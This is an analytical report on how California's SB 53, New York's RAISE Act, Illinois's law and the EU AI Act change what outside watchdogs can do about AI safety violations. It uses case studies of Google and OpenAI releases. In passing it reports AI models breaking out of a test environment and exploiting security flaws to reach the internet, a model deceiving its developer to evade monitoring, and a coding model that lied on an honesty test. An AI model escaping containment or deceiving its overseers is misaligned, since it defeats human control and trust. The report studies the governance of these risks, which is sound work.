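# How codified AI safety standards affect what outside critics can do about violations

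## Outside critics and the safety rules they invoke

AI safety standards are rules for how developers of the most capable AI systems should find and limit the risk of severe harm, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Until 2025, most of these rules were voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliged a company to keep. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since turned many of them into codified standards, which are set out in a fixed public text and legally binding. The change matters to the companies and to the authorities that enforce the law. It may also matter to outside critics, who belong to neither group and have spent several years pointing out broken promises when nobody had a duty to hear their complaints. It is still unclear whether codification gives these critics somewhere to take an allegation,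 and whether doing so helps when the penalties are small.

### The critics and the regulators

"Outside critic" here means a person or group with no role in an AI company that alleges the company broke a safety rule. The term covers quite different organisations. The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises and has accused OpenAI of breaching California's new law. Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, had petitioned and sued government agencies for decades before it took up AI. Some research institutes rate companies, as the Future of Life Institute does in an index that gives each major developer a letter grade for safety.

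Journalists do similar work. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to allow testing of their systems before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary promises were enough in that case, and the ministry replied that the newest agreements "speak for themselves". The reporters had a specific promise and evidence that companies had not kept it, but no official body was responsible for taking the matter further.

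Advocacy groups also help to write the rules. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the state's AI safety bill lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. Employees who raise an alarm about their own company are insiders, and the new laws in California and Illinois protect them from retaliation, but New York's does not.

A public regulator has powers that no critic has. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Regulators also have more information. California's law, archived by AGORA (2025) as *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires developers to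 send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious incidents and summaries of their assessments of risk from models they use internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records act. A watchdog sees what the company chooses or has to publish, with redactions, and from January 2027 an annual state report that pools and anonymises the incidents. But critics can choose their own targets and publish an accusation on evidence that a public prosecutor would think too weak to take to court.

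### From promises to statutes

The White House announced the first prominent set of AI safety promises in July 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to have their models tested internally and externally before release and to protect their model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The agreement set no penalty for breaking these promises.

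In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the UK and South Korea hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among them, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations joined later. The signatories promised to publish documents on how they would measure and limit severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

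A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, usually by defining levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Under a purely voluntary system, the company writes the framework, judges its own compliance, and can change the framework.

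California turned the framework into a legal duty with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened an expert group. The group's report led to SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described as "much narrower". The act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and make no materially false statement about its compliance. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single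 incident of a kind the act lists.

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 and then replaced most of it. The amendment Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act closer to California's, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs in some ways. It creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, and it charges large developers for the office's costs. A critic might one day also cite a small difference in wording. A Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each listed topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it.

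Illinois followed in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats California's definitions and adds a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so critics will have an outside auditor's account of the developer's compliance. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), no other American jurisdiction requires such an audit.

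The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is broader than the American statutes. It requires documentation from every provider of general-purpose AI models (those that can be used for many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American statutes leave out. A Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains these duties in more detail. Providers can choose not to sign the Code, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

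The four laws differ most in their dates and their penalties.

| | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
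| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Varies with severity, under the Code | Not in the Act itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

In December 2026, California and the EU are the only places where a critic can accuse a company of breaking an AI safety law already in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties. In Europe, the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the AI Office still gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

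The state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would write the three states' approach into federal law and override other state legislation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Little in these statutes was new to the companies. Much of SB 53 codifies what the major developers already claim to do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings, objecting only that not every developer reports consistently. The pattern extends beyond California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine bills, codes and company proposals, found that the most burdensome state bills failed while those that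 mirrored industry practice became law. This helps critics because a company can hardly call a rule unreasonable when it wrote the rule itself, but it also limits them because they can hold the company only to what it chose to write.

Supporters see good reason for designing the law this way. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The role of anyone outside the companies and government is less clear.

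### Standing, venue, sanction and legitimacy

Suppose a café puts up a sign promising to keep its food cold, and a neighbour notices that the fridge has stopped working. While the sign is only a promise, she can tell the owner or post a bad review. If the city then adopts a food safety code, she can also ring its inspectors.

A venue is any body that can receive an allegation and respond to it, such as the inspectorate, a court, a regulator, a treaty committee or an ombudsman. Standing is the right to bring a matter before a given venue. At the inspectorate, it may only mean that someone logs her complaint. In court, it means the right to sue, which the city may well have withheld from a neighbour who never ate at the café. A sanction is a penalty that an authority imposes for the breach, such as a fine or an order to close the kitchen.

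Legitimacy is harder to define because the word has two meanings. A café's hygiene certificate has sociological legitimacy if passers-by believe it deserves their trust, and normative legitimacy if it actually does. If the inspector never opened the fridge, the certificate would have no normative legitimacy, but people would still trust it and eat at the café.

### The claim in four steps

The case for thinking that codified standards help outside critics is a chain of four steps. Each can fail while the other three hold.

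1. **A written rule fixes what counts as a breach.** Without one, a critic and a company can argue indefinitely about what "responsible" development means. But a written rule can still be loose. Under SB 53 a developer may change its own framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies can also divide their promises between documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that addresses specific legal requirements, and kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go further than the law. Whether a promise that appears only in the older document falls under the legal duty is something lawyers could dispute.

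2. **Binding force gives some body the power to hear an allegation.** The promises that Politico's reporters checked in 2024 were clear enough, but no authority had the power to rule on them. Nor does a binding rule always bring an enforcer with it straight away. For a year after August 2025, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties under the AI Act while the AI Office could not yet enforce them.

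3. **Outsiders can reach that body.** A regulator may have ample powers and no obligation to open its door. All three American statutes let only the state's attorney general sue for the penalties. Their channels for the public are for reporting serious incidents, a much narrower category than breaches of a safety framework.

4. **The body's attention matters even when the penalty is small.** California's cap of $1 million per violation comes to less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company to which it applies, and to far less for the largest. The EU's ceiling is at least fifteen times higher as a share of turnover. If a Californian investigation changes what a company does, the fine is unlikely to be the main reason. The pressure would have to come from customers, investors, staff or legislators who take an official finding more seriously than a watchdog's press release. It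 is also possible that official attention mostly helps the company, which could then tell the same people that a regulator had looked into the matter and left its practices alone.

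## What changes when a safety promise becomes law

A promise can become law by degrees. A rule may be binding but too vague for anyone to break, or exact but with nobody to apply it. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and colleagues, offers a way to compare such cases. The article is about why some international agreements look much more like domestic law than others, and it treats legalization as a mix of obligation, precision and delegation.

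Obligation is how firmly a rule binds. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. For example, a city that requires cafés to keep their food cold creates an obligation. Setting a limit of 5°C makes the obligation precise, and giving inspectors the authority to apply it is a form of delegation.

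A rule can rank high on one of these and low on another. Cold War arms treaties bound the United States and the Soviet Union to exact limits on missiles, but no court could rule on a breach. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was also detailed, but its signatories deliberately left it non-binding.

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Low. The promises are voluntary. | Low to medium. A few name a specific disclosure; phrases such as "as appropriate" soften others. | None. No body can rule on a breach. |
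| SB 53 | High. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. | Medium. The act fixes topics and deadlines; the company fixes the thresholds and safeguards. | Medium. The Attorney General can sue, and a court would then interpret the text. No agency approves frameworks. |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | High. Providers have legal duties whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. | Medium. The Act's duties are general, and the detail is in a Code that providers may decline to sign. | High. The AI Office can demand documents, run evaluations, order changes and fine. |

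SB 53's precision is the hardest of these to rate. A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines thresholds of dangerous capability and how it protects unreleased model weights, but the developer decides what the thresholds are and what happens when a model crosses one. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act with ten principles for governing frontier AI and found only partial or vague alignment.

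Precision does not always help critics either. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report. Three require actual harm, and the fourth, a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that amendments had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. The incident fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under a looser definition, critics could at least have argued that the incident was covered.

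In *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope argued that this picture of law is too narrow. It counts formal features and leaves out much of what leads people to treat a rule as binding, such as a fair process for making it, its fit with established practice, and the habit of appealing to it when giving reasons. Customary international law is often imprecise and has no single author, yet states accept it as law. Finnemore and Toope borrow the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's list of qualities that rules need to work as law, including clarity, constancy over time, and a match between the announced rule and what officials do. On this view, a non-binding pledge can acquire some of law's force if everybody bases their arguments on it, and a statute that nobody applies can lose that force.

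Delegation measures whether a third party can decide a dispute, but it is a poor guide to whether an outsider can bring one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AI governance arrangements using tests from political theory, including whether the people affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reviewed. A regime could rank high on all three dimensions of legalization and still fail that test.

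### The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which anyone could use for free, and published nothing about its safety testing. The company had signed the Seoul commitments ten months earlier. Under Commitment VIII, signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks.

Google first said that it had issued no model card, a short safety report, because it considered the model experimental. Its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch this on 3 April, according to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, the campaign group that later organised the protest. Reporters then asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google's statement did not address the question, according to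 Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation of AI safety promises* (2025), although the company had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. Google published a model card on 16 April that did not mention outside testers. Twelve days later it added a reference to unnamed "third party external testers".

The British government did not take up the case. When a parliamentarian asked in July how the government assessed Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied that it expected signatories to "stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

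On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from parliamentarians accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025) reported 60 signatories, and *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI, 2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties. The signatories asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state for each release which governments and other outsiders had tested the model and when.

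Google DeepMind told TIME that it had not given the British institute access before the release, a fact reporters had been unable to get in April. But no official body had the job of deciding whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment, or whether a disclosure five months late satisfies commitment VIII.

The commitments' wording had been good enough for the critics' purposes. PauseAI conceded in its briefing that Google had broken only the spirit of commitment I, under which companies "should" consider external evaluations "as appropriate". It alleged an explicit violation only of commitment VIII, which allows a company to leave governments out of its testing but still asks it to explain their role. Finnemore and Toope would not be surprised that a promise with so little formal legal character drew an answer. It is unclear how much of that was due to the promise and how much to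 the 60 or so legislators, including a former defence secretary, who were asking about it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. High is the lower of the framework's two danger thresholds, below "Critical". For cyber capability, it means roughly that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of useful software flaws.

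Within days, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped a safeguard that this rating triggers. For models with High cyber capability, a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The worry is that a model good at hacking, running inside the company, could use that skill against the company's own controls.

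OpenAI replied that the safeguard was not required. The table's harms column describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, that it had recently realised its wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both capabilities, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

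The phrase OpenAI relies on is in the column about harms, and the column about safeguards contains no such condition. A reader could still apply the condition to both columns, since there is little point in guarding against a danger that cannot arise. But two other passages make OpenAI's reading harder to accept.

The first is a list of arguments that the company might use to show that a misaligned model is safe, starting with "Lack of Autonomous Capability". So the framework already allows OpenAI to argue in its report on safeguards that a model lacks autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group would check that claim. On OpenAI's reading, the same claim means that no safeguards are needed in the first place.

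The other passage is less clear. A separate table requires a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High or Critical capability in any of the main categories. This wording strongly supports the Midas Project, but its placement weakens that support, because it appears in the row on long-range autonomy, in a column headed "Potential response". Read literally, it would also have applied to the earlier GPT-5 models that OpenAI rated High for biology.

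*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the new text written before the dispute, identified cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It argued that the framework was not much of a commitment overall, because the sections on safeguards rarely specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure this, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular found that the model could not solve any of its tests of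 planning and running a multi-stage attack.

OpenAI also handled similar uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It rated the model High for cyber because it could not rule the capability out, but treated autonomy as absent because it had not found it.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, the alleged breach would follow largely from OpenAI's own account of what it had done. The company wrote that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

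In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that a company that finds its rules unclear should clarify them before it releases a model. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

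### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI designated the newer of its two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. It covers cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project searched OpenAI's next three major releases (the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September) for the risk tiers the framework describes and found none. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation on 14 September in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

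The Midas Project put the most stress on the gap around loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which has no such category. The company again said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

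The framework supports the allegation less directly than the news report suggests. OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model, and writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory and "may evolve substantially". In the framework, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations tailored to a model's capability, whereas Forlini reported that each tier brings its own mitigations.

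For cyber and biology, the missing tiers may be mostly a labelling issue. The definition of Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats, almost word for word, the definition of Critical in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, and the top CBRN tier does the same for biology. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber, so a reader can infer that it belongs in Tier 3. The older framework has no rating from which a reader could infer a tier for loss of control.

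SB 53 gives the Midas Project a stronger case. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. The act includes a model evading its developer's control among the sources of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates loss-of-control risks. OpenAI therefore either owed the public a summary of its loss-of-control assessment of GPT-6 Astra or, if it made no such assessment, seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI could still answer that it already published the summary under another name, perhaps in its tests of whether a model can speed up AI research, since the framework treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control. The act allows the summary to appear in a system card and does not require it to name a tier.

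No ruling or set of tiers had appeared by the time of Forlini's report. The Attorney General did announce an investigation of OpenAI, but Mission Local said it was about the July hack.

### Comparing the cases

Codification changed the companies' answers more than it changed the critics' arguments. PauseAI was already quoting a numbered clause and distinguishing its letter from its spirit when the clause was voluntary. Google left a direct question about government testing unanswered for months. After codification, OpenAI replied to the February allegation within days, cited the statute by name and argued about what its own words meant. It also had a new reason to be careful, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

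But the voluntary promise led Google to disclose something new, which was when the British institute had received its model. The allegations under SB 53 have mostly led to expressions of confidence.

Three disputes are too few to show that the law caused these differences. They also differ in the company, the promise and the accuser. Both disputes under SB 53 involve the same small watchdog and the same developer, OpenAI, which might have answered just as quickly without a statute. If a company settled an allegation early by correcting a document, the press may never have reported it. The cases do show that a critic can build a legal allegation entirely from a company's published documents, and that the company will dispute what the text means. No authority has decided such an allegation yet, so nobody knows how often they succeed.

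### Rules that companies write for themselves

The weak point of SB 53 is that companies legally held to whatever they write have a reason to write less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, describes two disputes that show how this could work. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework with a hard limit against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding, but anyone could see that the result exceeded it.

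Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that those for Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that it had done additional ones. Because the promise contained no number, critics had much less basis for disputing that answer. The difference between the two episodes gives companies a reason to keep numbers out of their safety promises.

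A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the legal document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, according to Gallagher, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that defines risk tiers but ties no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 the company dropped that policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably find nothing wrong.

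OpenAI's two documents show a similar division. The requirement at issue in February, misalignment safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, has no counterpart in the legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internal use only "in some cases". The 2025 Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In July, Calvin and Johnston argued from that text that the model behind the breakout had probably reached Critical (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed the levels it judges "acceptable", but does not promise to halt development.

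A critic could argue that the law applies to both documents, because OpenAI writes in the newer one that the two "together describe" its practices. OpenAI could answer that it designated only one as its framework under the act. In its announcement, OpenAI described the new document as applying "relevant parts" of the older approach, which suggests that the new document leaves other parts out.

A developer's power to change its own framework adds to the problem. Because it has 30 days to publish a change, a developer could, as the act is written, alter a rule, release a model under the new version and publish that version weeks later. In the meantime, critics would be checking the model against a rule that no longer applied. It is also unclear when explaining a rule amounts to changing it. OpenAI presented its note about "in conjunction with" as clarifying what it had always meant. If the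 note altered the rule, the act required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification.

There are respectable reasons to let companies write the rules. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball defends SB 53's lack of specific requirements much as Bailey does, by pointing to the pace of technical change. Rigid thresholds also have drawbacks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that the policy created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. If a clause would stop a company's business, its staff have a motive to find that the clause does not apply, so a vaguer but more honest document can be preferable.

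Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical standards, and suggests accounting as a model. An expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules for how American companies report their finances, but no such body exists for AI safety.

Under SB 53, even a thin framework is useful to critics. The company must address all ten topics, so it cannot skip an awkward one. If it weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and give reasons, and critics can then compare the two versions. The framework is also public from the start, whereas critics would first have to obtain a wholly internal policy.

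The duty of honesty extends further because it does not depend on what the framework contains. Besides false claims of compliance, the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company can write a vague rule to leave itself room to choose, but if it tells the public that its model passed rigorous tests for loss of control, it must have run those tests. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could also rest on this duty. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI wrote that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards", and critics can ask whether that fairly described a release without the misalignment safeguards.

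Before passing the act, the legislature weakened this duty by exempting developers' statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. OpenAI could claim good faith on long-range autonomy, since it disclosed the limits of its tests. But the exemption covers only statements. If the framework required the safeguards and OpenAI did not have them, then under the act's wording, honestly misreading the framework would not excuse the failure to comply.

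Vague drafting shifts the argument from whether a model needed a particular safeguard to whether the company followed its own procedure and described it truthfully. OpenAI promises in its new framework to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement might fail. A critic can point out that this document should exist, but unless OpenAI publishes it, only someone with the power to demand it can find out whether it exists and what it contains.

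## Complaining to a regulator

A neighbour who reports a café's broken fridge to the food inspectors may only have a right to have her call logged. Under a better system, the inspectors would have to tell her whether anyone visited and why they did or did not act. If they ignored her, she might be able to ask a court to make them decide. If they opened a case against the café, she might be able to take part, see the papers and respond to the owner.

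People use "right to complain" for any of four entitlements: to submit a complaint, to receive a reasoned answer, to have a court review the regulator's inaction, and to take part in the proceeding. A regulator can grant the first without any of the others. The table shows which of them are provided by the EU's AI Act, SB 53, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR gives complainants much stronger rights than the other two.

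| | Submit a complaint | Reasoned answer | Court review of inaction | Part in the proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, AI systems under the AI Office | Anyone | Not promised | Very doubtful | None offered |
| AI Act, duties of general-purpose model providers | Only businesses that build on the model | Not promised | Very doubtful | None offered |
| GDPR | The person whose data is at issue, or a nonprofit acting for them | Yes, on progress and outcome | Yes, in a national court | Varies by country |
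| SB 53 | Anyone can write to the Attorney General | No | Practically none | None |

### Who can complain under the AI Act

Under *Recital 170* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's website, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement should be able to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. A recital only explains a law's purpose, but Article 85 contains the formal right to complain.

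The AI Office receives such complaints through an online form. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They get a reference number and are told if the matter falls outside the AI Office's remit. The Commission does not promise to tell them what it decided or why. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that public interest organisations can use the form, so a watchdog group needs no personal connection to the case.

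The form is for complaints about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The AI Office supervises products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, as PPC Land explains in *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities. But by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

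The Commission tells people not to use the form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers. Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and summaries of training data. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An outside critic can therefore use the form to complain that a company's chatbot does not tell users they are talking to a machine, but has no form for complaining that the company never tested whether its model could escape human control.

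Complaints about those articles go through a separate channel for "downstream providers", the businesses that build an AI system on a general-purpose model. They must explain why they qualify, give reasons and email a signed form, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Under the legal text, in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024), they must also set out the facts and the provisions at issue.

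Downstream providers, which build products on another company's model, often know more about the model than a watchdog does, but they have little incentive to complain about its safety. Most want documents that help them build their own products, and they depend on the company they would be accusing. PPC Land notes that a downstream provider files under its own name, that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused company can read it to prepare a defence.

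An outside critic might try to qualify as a downstream provider by releasing an AI product. Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider includes anyone who puts an AI system on the market under their own name, even for free. A watchdog that offered Europeans a simple chatbot built on GPT-6 could therefore claim to qualify. But the Commission might see the chatbot as a pretext, and the watchdog would have to meet a provider's duties for as long as it ran the product.

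Critics could also argue that the exclusion is legally wrong, because the recital refers to infringements of the whole regulation. The Commission can reasonably reply that the same sentence refers to market surveillance authorities, while the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models. There is also a practical argument for the exclusion, since an open channel could overwhelm a small office with weak complaints. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. But requiring critics to give reasons and evidence, as downstream providers already must, would filter out weak complaints without excluding critics altogether.

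Two other groups can alert the AI Office to danger from a model. The first is insiders. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The Commission opened it in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those who may use it. EU law has protected them from retaliation for such reports only since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. A campaigner who bought a share in Google's parent company would gain little, since EU whistleblower law protects people who learned their information through work.

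The second is the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, it can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. A critic could send evidence to the panel's members, but Article 90 doesn't require them to read it.

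Outside critics thus have their weakest position under the AI Act on frontier safety. They can write to the AI Office, and it can act on what they send. But their letter has no more legal status than a newspaper article, and a critic who gets no reply cannot tell whether anyone has read it.

### What privacy complainants get

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone who believes that an organisation is misusing their personal data can complain to a national data protection authority, which must inform them of the progress and outcome. Article 78 lets them take the authority to court if it does not handle the complaint, leaves them without news for three months, or makes a decision they disagree with. Article 79 lets them sue the organisation itself.

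Few people would do all this alone, so Article 80 lets them appoint a nonprofit to act for them. Member states can also let nonprofits complain on their own initiative.

The best-known user of these rules is noyb, a Viennese nonprofit founded by the lawyer Max Schrems. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, it filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for pressing users into consenting. The French authority fined Google €50 million the following January, acting on complaints from noyb and a French group, La Quadrature du Net. The Irish authority took until January 2023 to fine Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram, and acted only after the other European authorities had overruled its more lenient draft.

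A complaint about Spotify shows how complainants can use the courts when a regulator delays. In January 2019 noyb alleged that the company had not given a user full access to his data. After more than three years without a decision from the Swedish authority, noyb took the authority to court. A Stockholm court agreed that the complainant could demand a decision, and in June 2023 the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million. The authority might eventually have reached a decision without the court case.

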